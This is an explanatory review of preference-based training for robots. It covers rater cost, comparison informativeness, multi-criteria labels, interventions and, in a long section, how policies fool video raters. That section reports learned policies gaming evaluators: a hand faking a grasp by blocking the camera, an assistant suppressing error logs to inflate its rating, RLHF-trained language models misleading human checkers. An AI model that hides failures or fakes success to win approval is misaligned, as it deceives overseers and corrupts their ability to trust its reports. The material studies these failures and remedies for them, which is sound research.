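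Even with the prior, the DeepMind agents were trained on a lot of feedback. Raters gave about 5.1 million marks on nearly 365,000 sessions, or around 30,000 hours of recordings. In Bleeding Edge, 100 comparisons were enough because the policy only had to choose between three pads. The DeepMind agents had to respond to almost anything a person might ask for in the house, and a few hundred judgements probably couldn't cover that. The researchers didn't measure how performance changed with the amount of feedback, so much less might have been enough.

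They tested whether repeating the process helps. For one task, building a tower, they collected 55,000 sessions with the imitation agent, trained a new agent on the feedback, and then collected 66,000 more sessions with the new agent. Each round produced a better agent, and the agent from the second round scored higher than humans on the task. With a good prior, the first judgements cover behaviour closer to what people want, but a policy that keeps improving will still need new judgements.

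When raters judge individual moments, they may mark down a necessary step that looks like a mistake, such as moving an object away from its destination to clear a path. The agent may then avoid that step even when it is the only way to succeed.

### Priors without preferences

Some of the best-known game agents also began with human play but never used human preferences. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II agent, learned from recorded human games before it trained by reinforcement learning. VPT (Video PreTraining), a Minecraft project, started from 70,000 hours of video. The videos did not record which keys the players pressed, so a separate model inferred them.

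Both projects then used programmed rewards, so the human data contributed only through the prior. Jelley and colleagues cite AlphaStar as evidence that imitation can provide a strong starting point in games where reinforcement learning from scratch is infeasible. In such games, as in Montezuma's Revenge, lacking a prior is a problem even when the reward is exactly right.

A broad prior can also give a policy habits that don't suit its next task. *Game-TARS* (2025) describes an agent that was pretrained on more than 20,000 hours of games and often pressed keys common in that data, such as W, even when they were invalid in the current game. To correct this, its developers randomly substituted the available actions during later training, so that the agent had to read its instructions to find out what each action did.

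A KL penalty would tend to preserve such habits, so the policy may need a weaker penalty, or some examples of correct key presses to imitate before preference training.

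## Why do human comparisons cost more and say less about robots?

Comparisons of robot behaviour cost more than comparisons of text mainly because a robot has to perform every behaviour in real time, though judging the behaviour isn't necessarily slower than judging text. Each comparison is also less informative, because a choice between two long videos doesn't show which moment or quality decided it.

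### Producing, watching and judging

Suppose each rollout lasts 60 seconds and someone then needs 30 seconds to put the objects back. Recording two new rollouts for each of 1,000 comparisons takes 2,000 rollouts, or 50 hours of robot time. Developers could instead record 45 rollouts and compare each one with all the others, which gives $45\times 44/2=990$ pairs from about 68 minutes of robot time.

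The table assumes that a rater watches both videos side by side at normal speed and then takes five seconds to decide.

| Cost | 1,000 pairs of fresh rollouts | All 990 pairs of 45 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Producing the behaviour | 50 hours | 68 minutes |
| Watching it | 16.7 hours | 16.5 hours |
| Judging it | 1.4 hours | 1.4 hours |

Reuse removes about 98% of the robot time but almost none of the viewing.

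Running a robot usually takes a person's time too. Wang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) point out in *R2S-Eval* that every trial on a real robot needs someone to set the scene, monitor the hardware and reset the objects. In their measurements, the operator's time grew roughly in proportion to the number of trials.

Some tasks are quicker than the example. In *Real2Sem2Real* (2026), a person controlling an arm remotely took about 48 seconds per demonstration, including resets. But published totals are hard to compare. *Mulligan* (2026) notes that papers on training real robots differ in how they treat scripted resets, planned stops and computing time, and its own figures leave out resets and object placement.

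A chatbot can produce two answers in seconds, but people need time to read them. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), 21 people took just under a minute on average to judge each set of chatbot responses. The contractors who compared very short clips of simulated robots in 2017 needed only 3 to 5 seconds per comparison. So robot comparisons cost more mainly because the behaviour is more expensive to produce, at least when the robot is physical.

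Simulation can reduce the robot time needed for comparisons. Wang and colleagues built a simulator to match their real robot and tasks, and success rates in the two settings differed by only about 2 percentage points on average. They could then record 1,400 videos per policy without running the robot. But they had first collected 3,525 real trajectories. They also trained separate versions of the policies on simulated data, so the videos showed close counterparts of the real policies. Such videos are good enough for ranking policies but less suitable for correcting a particular robot's mistakes.

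### What reused rollouts can't supply

If a rater never contradicts an earlier answer, all 990 comparisons amount to one ranking of 45 rollouts. There are $45!$ possible rankings, so the answers contain at most $\log_2(45!)\approx 186$ bits of information, while 1,000 comparisons of fresh pairs could contain up to 1,000 bits. A standard sorting algorithm would find the same ranking with about 200 comparisons. The other 790 would mostly help average out the rater's mistakes.

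Reusing old rollouts also can't supply new behaviour. If a policy succeeds in 1% of rollouts, a set of 45 has only a 36% chance of containing at least one success, while a set of 2,000 would contain about 20. Raters can still rank the failures, as they did for the simulated robots in 2017. But once the policy changes, comparisons of its old rollouts may not cover its new mistakes, so someone has to run the robot again.

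Developers can also use each rollout in several comparisons. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 295 comparisons from 128 rollouts of a robot putting toast on a plate. At 90 seconds each, 128 rollouts would take 3.2 hours of robot time, while recording a new pair for every comparison would take almost 15 hours.

Language-model developers have used far more comparisons. InstructGPT's reward model learned from rankings of several answers to each of 33,000 prompts, and the 2019 experiment on continuing text in a chosen style used 5,000 comparisons. With fresh rollouts, the robot in the example would have to run nonstop for ten days to produce 5,000 comparisons, and for 69 days to produce one for each of InstructGPT's prompts.

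Recent robot studies are much smaller. Torne and colleagues collected between 239 and 325 pairs for each of their real tasks. For *PAWS* (2026), ten people made 500 comparisons in total for each of two simulated tasks. A robot that only has to plate toast should need fewer comparisons than a chatbot that has to answer almost any request, so these numbers don't show how many a general household robot would need.

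### At most one bit per answer

A choice between two options provides at most one bit of information, as *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020) notes. It usually provides less, because raters make mistakes. If either rollout is equally likely to be better and the rater picks the better one with probability $p$, the answer provides

$$1-h(p),\qquad h(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

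bits about which is better. A rater who is right 95% of the time provides about 0.71 bits per answer. At 73%, which is what the Bradley-Terry formula predicts when the scores differ by 1, the answer provides only 0.16 bits. The information also shrinks as the reward model improves, because the model can already predict most of the answers.

The same limit applies to comparisons of chatbot answers, which can also be long. But a reward model built from a pretrained language model can already represent much of what makes an answer good, so one bit can help it a lot. A reward model that starts from random weights has to use the same bit to learn what a cup is and why dropping it is bad.

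The label also doesn't identify which moment led the rater to prefer a rollout. A robot that acts 20 times a second takes 1,200 actions in a 60-second rollout, but the reward model predicts the preference using only each rollout's total score. If a rater prefers rollout A, a reward model that gives A three points for its careful grasp fits the label as well as one that gives A three points for pausing at the end. More comparisons can distinguish these explanations only if some rollouts contain the grasp without the pause.

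Shorter clips narrow down which moment determined the rater's preference, but two short clips may show different stages of the task. A rater can't easily say whether a good grasp in one is better than a good placement in the other.

Luck also makes the labels less informative, because nobody can recreate exactly the same physical situation for two robot rollouts, whereas two chatbot answers can respond to exactly the same prompt. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) describes a shirt-folding policy that succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts from carefully matched starting positions, then failed all 8 attempts from the same positions after someone reorganised the lab. If conditions change between two rollouts, a rater may prefer one mainly because it had an easier start.

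### Success, speed and care in one answer

People who watch the same attempt can also disagree about whether it succeeded. Kress-Gazit and colleagues recall that three of them watched a robot pour ice from a cup into a sink, hesitate, put the cup on the table and tip it over. Two called the attempt a failure and the third called it a success.

In *RoboArena*, Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) measured how often an overall preference differs from a judgement of progress. Evaluators at seven universities compared seven robot policies on the same model of arm. They chose their own scenes and tasks, then ran two policies one after the other without knowing which was which. For each of 612 comparisons, they gave both policies a progress score from 0 to 100, chose the one they preferred and explained why.

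In 11% of the comparisons, the preference disagreed with the scores. Either the scores were equal but the evaluator still preferred one policy, or the evaluator preferred the policy with the lower score. The written explanations for some of the ties show what the scores had missed:

- Both policies moved a computer mouse to the right place, but one dropped it too early and had to pick it up again.
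- Both put a cup on the table, but one then kept grabbing at it.
- Both nearly closed a drawer, but some plastic food distracted one of them halfway through.

These preferences all look reasonable and contain real information about quality, but an algorithm that receives only the choice can't tell whether the evaluator cared about speed, confidence or tidiness. Preferences and scores agreed in the other 89% of comparisons, so most preferences in this experiment were at least consistent with progress on the task.

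Atreya and colleagues ranked their seven policies well with about 100 comparisons. Ranking policies is a much smaller problem than training one. Seven policies have 5,040 possible rankings, so finding the right one takes only about 12 bits of information, whereas a reward model has to score behaviour it has never seen.

Raters' preferences can also differ from the reward a scripted teacher uses. When Cao and colleagues showed volunteers hard-to-judge pairs of clips, most preferred the clip with the lower programmed reward because the higher-scoring movement looked clumsy or indirect.

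Asking raters only for an overall preference can lose information even when they agree about each quality. Suppose one robot picks up toast with its gripper, which is unhygienic, and another uses a spatula but drops the toast. If half the raters care more about hygiene and half care more about dropping, their overall preferences split evenly, even though they would all give the same answers to "Which was cleaner?" and "Which was less likely to drop the toast?"

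### Asking about several qualities

Torne and colleagues therefore ask raters to compare the same two videos on several criteria. Raters can name the criteria themselves, in ordinary language, and can call the videos equal on any of them. The reward model receives the name of a criterion, such as "speed", along with the video. Its training loss is the usual reward-model loss, summed over the criteria.

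The policy then learns to imitate all the recorded rollouts, good and bad, with each rollout's scores included in the policy's instructions. A fast but careless rollout might have a high score for speed and a low one for hygiene. When the robot is in use, its developers ask for high scores on every quality they want.

On the toast task, raters wrote their own criteria. They used 41 labels, which fell into six broad topics, and made more than 1,477 separate judgements across the 295 pairs. On the other three real tasks, the researchers chose the criteria in advance, so most of the real-robot evidence is about using several criteria rather than letting raters invent them.

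Raters also made each judgement about 1.85 times as fast as a single overall preference, because they could answer several questions after watching a pair once. With five questions per pair, a rater would spend about 2.7 times as long on the pair but provide five labels. The labels may overlap, since a robot that drops the toast probably also does badly on plating quality.

The table shows average success on the four real tasks, with 20 rollouts per method on each task. The policies trained with one overall preference used the same recipe as those trained with several criteria.

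| Training data | Set a table | Plate toast | Fold shorts | Cube in chosen bowl | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 68% | 15% | 10% | 33% | 31% |
| Demonstrations and successful rollouts | 65% | 30% | 25% | 29% | 37% |
| One overall preference, same number of pairs | 64% | 0% | 25% | 43% | 33% |
| One overall preference, more pairs | 77% | 10% | 30% | 19% | 34% |
| Several criteria | 94% | 70% | 55% | 81% | 75% |

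The method beat the next best, an imitation policy trained on demonstrations and successful rollouts, by 38 percentage points. The policies trained on overall preferences did no better on average than that imitation policy, even when raters compared enough extra pairs to supply a similar number of labels on most tasks.

The bowl task makes the advantage look somewhat larger than it otherwise might. Torne and colleagues designed it to test whether users can direct the robot to any of three bowls, and an overall preference cannot specify a bowl. Without that task, the method averages 73% and the imitation policy averages 40%, so the advantage is still 33 points.

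Results in simulation were more mixed. One task was to put a piece of bread and then a can into the correct boxes without dropping them. Policies trained on several criteria succeeded 84% of the time, compared with 79% for policies trained on the same number of overall preferences. That difference is smaller than the uncertainty across three training runs. The criteria probably rarely conflicted in this task, since a rollout that gently puts both objects in the right boxes in the right order is better on every criterion.

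On that task, the way the policy learned from the rewards mattered more than the number of criteria. When Torne and colleagues averaged the scores across all criteria and weighted high-scoring rollouts more heavily during imitation, the success rate was only 18%. Policies given a single overall score in their instructions reached 73%, even with the smaller set of comparisons.

The benefit was clearer in the other simulated task. The robot had to put a nut on the right-hand peg quickly, but its demonstrations included fast placements only for the left-hand peg. The policy that used separate criteria for speed and peg combined fast placement with the right-hand peg, and took about a third less time than the policy that used overall preferences.

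Pretraining helped with all the real tasks. The policies started from $\pi_{0.5}$, a vision-language-action model, and the reward models started from a pretrained vision-language model. The results therefore show that poor labels can hold back a robot even with a prior, but not that better labels can replace the prior. Someone also has to produce new rollouts as the policy improves and choose which scores to ask for.

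### Choosing better questions

An algorithm can also try to make each answer more useful by choosing which pair to show next. A common method picks the pair that maximizes

$$I(w;q)=H(q)-\mathbb{E}_w\big[H(q\mid w)\big],$$

where $q$ is the rater's answer, $w$ describes what the rater wants and $H$ is entropy. The first term is large when the algorithm can't predict the answer. The second is small when a rater who knew what they wanted would find the choice easy. In the ideal case, ten such questions could identify one reward function among 1,024.

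*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses this approach to fill gaps in demonstrations. Someone showing a robot arm how to carry coffee might keep it away from a laptop but forget about the person nearby. The algorithm keeps what it learned about the laptop, ignores irrelevant objects and discards what it inferred about distance from the person. Its questions then focus on that distance.

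In simulation, this improved the reward of the chosen trajectories by an average of 13% after five questions, compared with standard question selection. The largest improvement was 30.8%, after four questions in one of the 20 test configurations. In a study with 12 people, the better starting beliefs improved the results after ten questions, and so did an explanation of what to look for. The explanations also made the questions easier to answer.

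These numbers are small, but the algorithm was given the features of a movement that could matter, such as distance from the laptop and the angle of the cup, and only had to learn how much weight to give each one. Those features are a strong prior, though in the reward rather than the policy. A neural network that learns from camera images has far more possibilities to rule out. In the 2017 experiments, choosing pairs by disagreement sometimes worked worse than choosing them at random.

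The method also needs a large collection of behaviour to choose from. Merker and colleagues generated 50,000 arm movements for each simulated scene, which is easy when the arm only has to carry an object through the air. They showed participants simulations because running arbitrary movements on a real robot would be unsafe. A safety filter would solve that problem but also remove the bad behaviour that raters need to reject.

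Computation also slows the collection of comparisons. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) notes that each question depends on all the earlier answers, so the rater has to wait while the algorithm updates its estimate of the reward function and searches for the next pair. Asking several questions at once reduces the waiting, but the algorithm can't use the answer to one when it chooses the others.

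### Treating interventions as preferences

A person who watches a robot and takes over when it is about to make a mistake provides a different kind of comparison, in which they prefer their own action to the robot's. The intervention shows at least roughly when things went wrong and supplies a better action, so it carries more than the one bit of information in a choice between two existing actions.

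Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, used interventions to train a real Franka arm whose policy began with nearly random actions. They also gave it a few successful demonstrations and an image network pretrained on photographs. Whenever the operator took over, the algorithm stored the operator's action $a_p$ and the action $a_w$ that the policy had proposed. Training then reduced

$$\beta(s)\big(\lVert a-a_p\rVert-\lVert a-a_w\rVert\big),$$

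which moves the policy's current action $a$ towards the operator's and away from the rejected one. The weight $\beta(s)$ is larger in situations where the operator's action still seems better than the policy's. The policy also learned by reinforcement learning from an automatic signal of success.

After training, the arm pressed a bell in every test. It pushed a ball successfully in 70% of attempts, compared with 46% for the best alternative, and moved a sandbag successfully in 68%, compared with 66%. It also worked fairly well with imprecise help. When operators only moved the arm to safety instead of towards its goal, its success rate with the sandbag fell to 52%, while that of an alternative based more on imitation fell from 66% to 30%.

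But the interventions couldn't replace the task reward. Without reinforcement learning, success on the bell task fell from 100% to 34%. Mo and colleagues also found that longer tasks were harder to learn, so interventions don't remove the difficulty of making many correct decisions in a row.

In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a headset shows the operator the robot's planned movement for the next second and a half, so the operator can spot an error and take over before the robot makes it. The policy keeps planning in the background, so each rejected plan can be paired with what the robot did from the same position.

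They tested this on four real tasks, using policies trained on three to ten demonstrations and five episodes with corrections. The table shows average success when the policies imitated the corrections and when they learned to prefer the corrections to the rejected plans.

| When the operator corrected the robot | Imitation | Preference training |
|---|---|---|
| After or during an error | 37% | 31% |
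| Before an expected error | 40% | 54% |
| A mixture of both | 52% | 12% |

Preference training was better when all the corrections came early, but it collapsed when the researchers mixed early and late ones. Perhaps the mixture favoured conflicting movements, since only the late corrections include recovering from a mistake. Plain imitation of the mixture did almost as well as preference training at its best, so this experiment is only weak evidence that interventions work better as preferences than as extra demonstrations.

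Other ways of using interventions also involve some guesswork about which actions were mistakes. *Human-assisted Robotic Policy Refinement via Action Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a method that marks a fixed number of actions before each intervention as undesirable. This is sensible if the mistake happened just before the operator reacted, but it marks the wrong actions if the robot went wrong much earlier.

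More interventions help, with diminishing returns. In *PreferenceFlow* (2026), a model trained on interventions guided an otherwise unchanged policy. Average success across four tasks rose from 69% with no intervention episodes to 78.5% with 10 and 90.5% with 50. The first 10 episodes added 9.5 percentage points and the last 10 added 1.5.

Interventions still require robot time, and the operator has to watch live and be able to control the robot well. When the operator does nothing, the robot may be doing well, or the operator may not have noticed a problem. If a policy rarely does anything right, the operator has to take over almost all the time, and the interventions amount to demonstrations.

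## How can a policy fool people who judge it from video?

When people judge a policy from video, training rewards whatever looks right on camera. If the video doesn't show the difference between real success and something that resembles it, raters will reward both, and more comparisons from the same camera won't help them tell the two apart.

### The fake grasp

The best-known case comes from OpenAI's 2017 post about learning from human preferences. A robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to move between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to help raters judge depth, and wrote that this addressed the problem.

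They published an animation and a few sentences about it, which show that the problem can happen. They didn't report how often the policy did this, how many raters it fooled, or how well raters judged the clips with and without the lines.

It also doesn't show that the policy intended to deceive anyone. Reinforcement learning makes rewarded actions more likely, and raters rewarded clips in which the hand seemed to hold the object. That would be enough to produce the behaviour even in a policy with no representation of cameras or raters.

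### Two policies and one camera

Suppose raters approve any clip in which the hand covers the object. An honest policy produces that look in 60% of tries, and each of those is a real grasp. A blocking policy produces it in 95% of tries and never grasps anything. If only one of two clips has the right look, raters pick it, and otherwise they split evenly. The blocking policy then wins

$$0.95\times0.40+\tfrac12\,(0.95\times0.60+0.05\times0.40)=67.5\%$$

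of comparisons. The formula simplifies to $\tfrac12+\tfrac12(a_b-a_h)$, where $a_b$ and $a_h$ are the approval rates of the blocking and honest policies.

If a second camera always shows what actually happened, the blocking policy's approval rate falls to zero and its win rate is only 20%, all of it from ties. The table also includes cameras that reveal the blocking only some of the time.

| How often a second camera reveals the trick | Honest policy approved | Blocking policy approved | Blocking policy wins |
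|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 60% | 95% | 67.5% |
| In 20% of tries | 60% | 76% | 58% |
| In 50% of tries | 60% | 47.5% | 44% |
| Always | 60% | 0% | 20% |

The honest policy does better as long as the second camera reveals the trick in more than about 37% of tries.

More labels from the first camera make the wrong answer more certain. The honest policy has an 11% chance of winning the majority with 11 comparisons, but only about a 1 in 7,000 chance with 101. Extra labels don't help here because every rater makes the same mistake for the same reason, and averaging removes only random mistakes.

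Agreement between raters is weak evidence that they are right, because people who watch a fake grasp from the same angle will probably all make the same mistake. This applies even when agreement is very high, as in *BOT-Scale* (2026), where eight people scored 800 videos of simulated robots and their average scores were so consistent that a ninth rater would have improved reliability by only an estimated 0.003.

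In the fake grasp, the raters themselves are fooled, so the reward model may predict their judgements perfectly, and asking them again produces more approval. The reward-model loopholes that Ibarz and colleagues found in Atari games are different, because their scripted teacher could detect the bad behaviour and mark it down once it became common.

### Rewarding what raters believe

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, give a formal account of raters who see only part of what happens. Let $G(\tau)$ be the true value of a run $\tau$, and $o(\tau)$ what the rater sees of it. The rater considers which runs could have produced that view and judges by their average value:

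$$G_{\mathrm{obs}}(\tau)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau'\sim B(\cdot\mid o(\tau))}\big[G(\tau')\big],$$

where $B$ is the rater's belief about what really happened. Given unlimited comparisons, standard RLHF favours the policy with the highest average $G_{\mathrm{obs}}$, whatever its average $G$.

Lang and colleagues define two ways that training on such judgements can fail. In deceptive inflation, the trained policy leads raters to overestimate it by more than they would the truly best policy, which makes it look better. In overjustification, it leads raters to underestimate it by less than they would the best policy, but it does a worse job as a result. They prove that at least one of these failures must occur if the policy that scores highest under RLHF isn't truly the best and the truly best policy doesn't tie with it for the highest score. The proof assumes that each situation always produces the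 same view. The result also applies to DPO, which learns from the same judgements.

The policy RLHF selects looks better than the best policy but is worse, so the gap between how good it looks and how good it is must be larger. That gap is the average overestimate minus the average underestimate, so either the overestimate is larger or the underestimate is smaller than for the best policy.

In one example, a software assistant installs graphics drivers, which earns 1 point, and can then try to install CUDA, a package for computing on graphics chips. Suppose the attempt succeeds half the time. Success adds 10 points, a visible failure subtracts 5, and a hidden failure subtracts 6, because people dislike having errors hidden from them. The evaluator sees only a log, and the assistant can suppress error messages.

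When the log doesn't mention CUDA, the evaluator thinks the assistant is equally likely to have stopped after the drivers, which totals 1, or to have hidden a failure, which totals −5. The evaluator therefore values the log at the average, −2. A visible failure totals −4, so hiding a failure makes it look 2 points better when it is really 1 point worse.

| What the assistant does | True average | Average as the evaluator sees it |
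|---|---|---|
| Stops after the drivers | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| Tries CUDA and shows any errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any errors | 3.0 | 4.5 |

RLHF selects the assistant that hides errors, a behavior called deceptive inflation. To prevent this, the evaluator would have to be more than 83% sure that a silent log meant a hidden failure.

But an evaluator's suspicion can also cause trouble. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time and the evaluator is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure. The assistant should stop after the drivers and collect its 1 point, but the evaluator estimates that this is worth −4.4. The evaluator correctly values an open attempt to install CUDA at −2.5, so RLHF trains the assistant to make the attempt. This is overjustification, because the assistant makes a bad attempt just to show that it isn't hiding one. A robot might similarly keep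 lifting a cup towards the camera to show its grip when it should be putting the cup away.

### What knowing the rater's beliefs can recover

If developers knew exactly what raters believed, they could build those beliefs into the reward model. Lang and colleagues find that this recovers the true reward in some cases but not in others, even with unlimited comparisons.

In the fake grasp, suppose a rater who sees the hand cover the object is 90% sure that it is a real grasp, and values the clip at 0.9. That value is an average:

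$$0.9\times r(\text{grasp})+0.1\times r(\text{block})=0.9.$$

A reward of 1 for grasping and 0 for blocking fits this equation. So does a reward of 0.5 for grasping and 4.5 for blocking, which would train the robot to block. Comparisons that use only this view can't distinguish these two rewards. Other views can distinguish them, for example if a later part of the clip shows the object leaving the table.

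Lang and colleagues tested accounting for the evaluator's beliefs in four simple cases, using a simulated evaluator whose beliefs they knew. Standard RLHF never found the best policy. Accounting for the evaluator's beliefs found it in three cases, one of which they attribute to luck. In the fourth, the assistant still hid its errors. They also prove that when the feedback is enough to determine the true reward, small mistakes about the evaluator's beliefs cause only small mistakes in the inferred reward. But real raters' beliefs would be hard to write down, and they differ from person to person.

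*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) suggests a simpler precaution for some cases, which is to train the reward model only on what the rater saw. A reward model that also received the robot's sensor data might learn that an empty hand is good, because the rater approved attempts in which the sensors showed the hand was empty. The precaution removes this source of error but wouldn't fix the fake grasp. The reward model would give real and fake grasps the same score, and the blocking policy would still earn more reward because its grasps look successful more often.

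### Would a human-like prior help?

A prior learned from people would probably help prevent the fake grasp, because people picking things up don't usually block the camera's view with an empty hand. For a policy that starts from random movements, blocking the view may be much easier than grasping. If such a policy blocks the view in 1 of every 100 tries and grasps the object in 1 of every 10,000, raters will approve 100 fakes for every real grasp.

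A good prior also makes cheating less worthwhile. If the honest policy grasps the object in 98% of tries instead of 60%, the blocking policy wins only 48.5% of comparisons, even with one camera.

But the prior doesn't correct the labels. Raters will still approve blocked views, so the prior protects the robot only while the KL penalty is strong enough, as with the exploit in the earlier cup example.

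*CriticHack* (2026) describes a similar problem in a robot policy that already had some skill before it was fine-tuned to open a drawer. The judge was a reward model that scored camera images, not a person. The policy's success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but it also learned to act on the wrong object. The same thing happened with another reward model and on a physical robot.

This happened even when the reward model scored successes above failures. Training replaces the lowest-scoring runs with anything that scores higher, including wrong-object failures that score fairly well. A rising success rate doesn't rule out the problem, but developers can test for it before training by scoring runs of the initial policy.

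### Text can fool people too

Language models start with rich priors, so if RLHF makes them better at fooling people, a missing prior can't fully explain why policies fool people. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF has this effect, using reading questions and programming problems.

For the reading questions, 35 evaluators had three minutes to check a model's answer and argument against a passage of about 5,000 tokens. For the programming problems, ten students had ten minutes to check a program and could run their own tests. The table shows how often they accepted wrong outputs on problems that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

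| Task and training reward | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | After RLHF | Change in overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% | +6.0 points |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | +14.3 points |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. Evaluators spent about as long or longer on the tuned models' outputs as on the untuned models' outputs, so laziness doesn't explain the result. The tuned models made up more convincing evidence and wrote programs that were harder to read, and some of their wrong programs passed every test an evaluator wrote.

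A later review of the code makes these numbers less impressive. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the reward models for the reading task never saw the passage. The language model saw only the beginning of it, which in about 86–88% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound correct.

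They fixed these problems for the general reward model and switched to a newer language model. RLHF then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They didn't rerun the other two settings or repeat the study with people. They don't dispute that training on human approval can reward misleading behaviour, but they think the effects originally reported are probably much too large, and that seems right.

The flawed setup is still quite informative about judging policies from video, because a reward model without access to the passage is in much the same position as a rater who can't see behind the robot's hand. In both cases, training can only reward what looks right. Wen and colleagues' results are therefore better evidence about what happens when the judge lacks the decisive facts than about ordinary RLHF.

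This problem also occurs outside control, but it may be harder to fix in control. Evaluators with more time can read a whole passage or write more tests for code, but rewatching the same video won't show them what is behind the hand.

*RLHS* (2025) argues that the underlying problem is uncertainty in general, including about what will happen next, and proposes collecting feedback in hindsight. This could mean judging a grasp only after the robot has tried to carry the object.

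### How often do people misjudge robot video?

People seem to judge ordinary robot videos well when the outcome is visible. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026), 307 of 326 participants (94%) agreed with the experimenters about whether a robot had succeeded. Much of the disagreement was about a robot that put a reusable thermos in the trash, which participants could judge correctly only if they knew what the robot should have done.

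Participants were worse at saying what had gone wrong. When asked whether the robot had trouble physically moving a bottle, 29% gave an answer that didn't match the kind of failure the experimenters had staged. A rater might therefore correctly reject a clip but misidentify why the robot failed.

Accuracy can fall sharply when the video doesn't show the decisive evidence. In *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes* (2025), 17 people watched users talk to a robot and tried to tell from the users' faces and body language whether the robot had made a mistake. They did no better than chance. The study involved conversation rather than object handling, but the difficulty is similar.

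The video itself can also be wrong. Some developers use world models, which generate video of the predicted results of a robot's actions. In *World Models Dream of Success* (2026), three volunteers watched generated clips of 15 actions that had failed in reality, and the majority judged 8 of them successful. After the researchers corrected the model's bias towards success, the volunteers judged none of them successful. Both times, the volunteers may have accurately described what the clips showed.

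None of these studies trained a robot on the raters' answers and then checked whether the raters made more mistakes, as Wen and colleagues did for text. The 94% figure is therefore probably too optimistic for preference training, which optimizes for whatever raters approve of. In the two-policy example, raters could judge nearly every clip correctly at first, then get nearly all of them wrong once the policy learned to block the camera.

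### Would an AI judge do better?

AI judges cost less than human judges but have a similar weakness. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,197 recorded robot attempts from 14 sources. The best averaged 77% accuracy, with successes and failures weighted equally so that guessing scores 50%. The models did well when an object's movement revealed the outcome, but none exceeded 60% on assembly tasks that depended on contact between parts. They also tended to predict success when the evidence was ambiguous, which a policy exploits when it fakes a grasp.

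More recent judges do better, at least in some settings. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) reports 95.2% accuracy, weighted the same way, on new recordings of one model of robot arm. On recordings from unfamiliar labs and robots, its judge ranked a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 89% of the time. The model it was built from did so 90% of the time, so the extra training on robot videos didn't help there.

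### Getting better evidence

Adding cameras is the most obvious remedy. *Grounded World Model* (2026) describes an automated scorer that averaged its scores from two cameras. Averaging corrected the weaker view's error and kept all of the stronger view's correct choices. But two cameras can still share a blind spot, and a policy trained on both views will be rewarded for exploiting it.

Raters can also check what the robot actually achieved. *PROVE* (Lyu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses an AI model that writes down what success should look like before it sees the result. The model then checks those conditions in six frames from each of three cameras, taken from the end of the attempt. On 6,500 simulated attempts, its verdicts matched human labels 96.8% of the time, compared with 69.1% for the simulator's built-in checks.

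The simulator accepted a mug lying on its side because the mug was near the coffee dispenser and the gripper was out of the way. A scripted teacher that relied on such checks would reward the wrong behaviour too, even with the simulator's exact data. But Lyu and colleagues treated the human labels as the truth, so any mistake that people and PROVE both made would count as agreement.

A final image may also not show how the robot got there. In another of their examples, a robot was told to lower the heat under a kettle but turned the knob up instead. The knob ended within the low range, so only a comparison with the starting position revealed the mistake.

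Touch and force sensors seem well suited to detecting the fake grasp, since an empty gripper registers no contact with an object. *Learning Force-Regulated Robotic Manipulation with a Low-Cost Tactile-Force-Controlled Gripper* (2026) notes that the image changes only subtly when a gripper makes contact, so the force it needs is hard to infer from vision. *Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras* (2026) found that touch sensing improved robot policies most on contact-heavy tasks when the robot had no wrist camera. Both results concern robot performance, so they only suggest that the same signals would help raters.

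*How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (Bedi, 2026) gives some evidence against relying on a robot's internal sensors alone. It examines simulated attempts that a crude automatic check had wrongly marked as successes. When one arm passed a cube to another, data from the arms' joints exposed 97% of the false successes. When the arms had to insert a peg, joint data exposed 65%, while an image of the final state exposed 94%. Adding force data made no measurable difference. Bedi warns that the joint-data results depend on tiny speed differences that a real robot's sensors would miss.

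So the best check depends on the task. Force readings might easily show that a hand is empty but give little evidence of whether a peg is in the right hole. An easier option is to design the task so that it produces visible evidence, for instance by having the robot carry the object to another table before anyone judges the grasp.

Inspecting the robot in person gives the fullest view, but it takes the most human time and still involves judgement. In *LLM4Robot-Bench* (2026), an observer judged real robots by eye and accepted attempts to line up a charger once the alignment "appeared adequate".

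Inspecting a small sample of tries won't correct the labels by itself. If someone inspects a random 10% of tries in the two-policy example, the blocking policy still wins about 63% of comparisons. Inspections are more useful for detecting the deception. If a policy fakes the grasp in 5% of its tries, 50 random inspections have a 92% chance of catching it at least once, and the developers can then move the camera and discard the misleading labels.

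## Does preference fine-tuning work on robots that have a pretrained policy?

Preference fine-tuning can improve robots that have a pretrained policy, but so far the gains are smaller and less reliable than for chatbots. Vision-language-action models (VLAs) are a good test of the missing-prior explanation because they are trained on images and text, and then on large collections of robot demonstrations. If the missing prior were the whole problem, DPO should work on VLAs much as it does on language models, but most of the successes come from methods that change DPO, the feedback or both.

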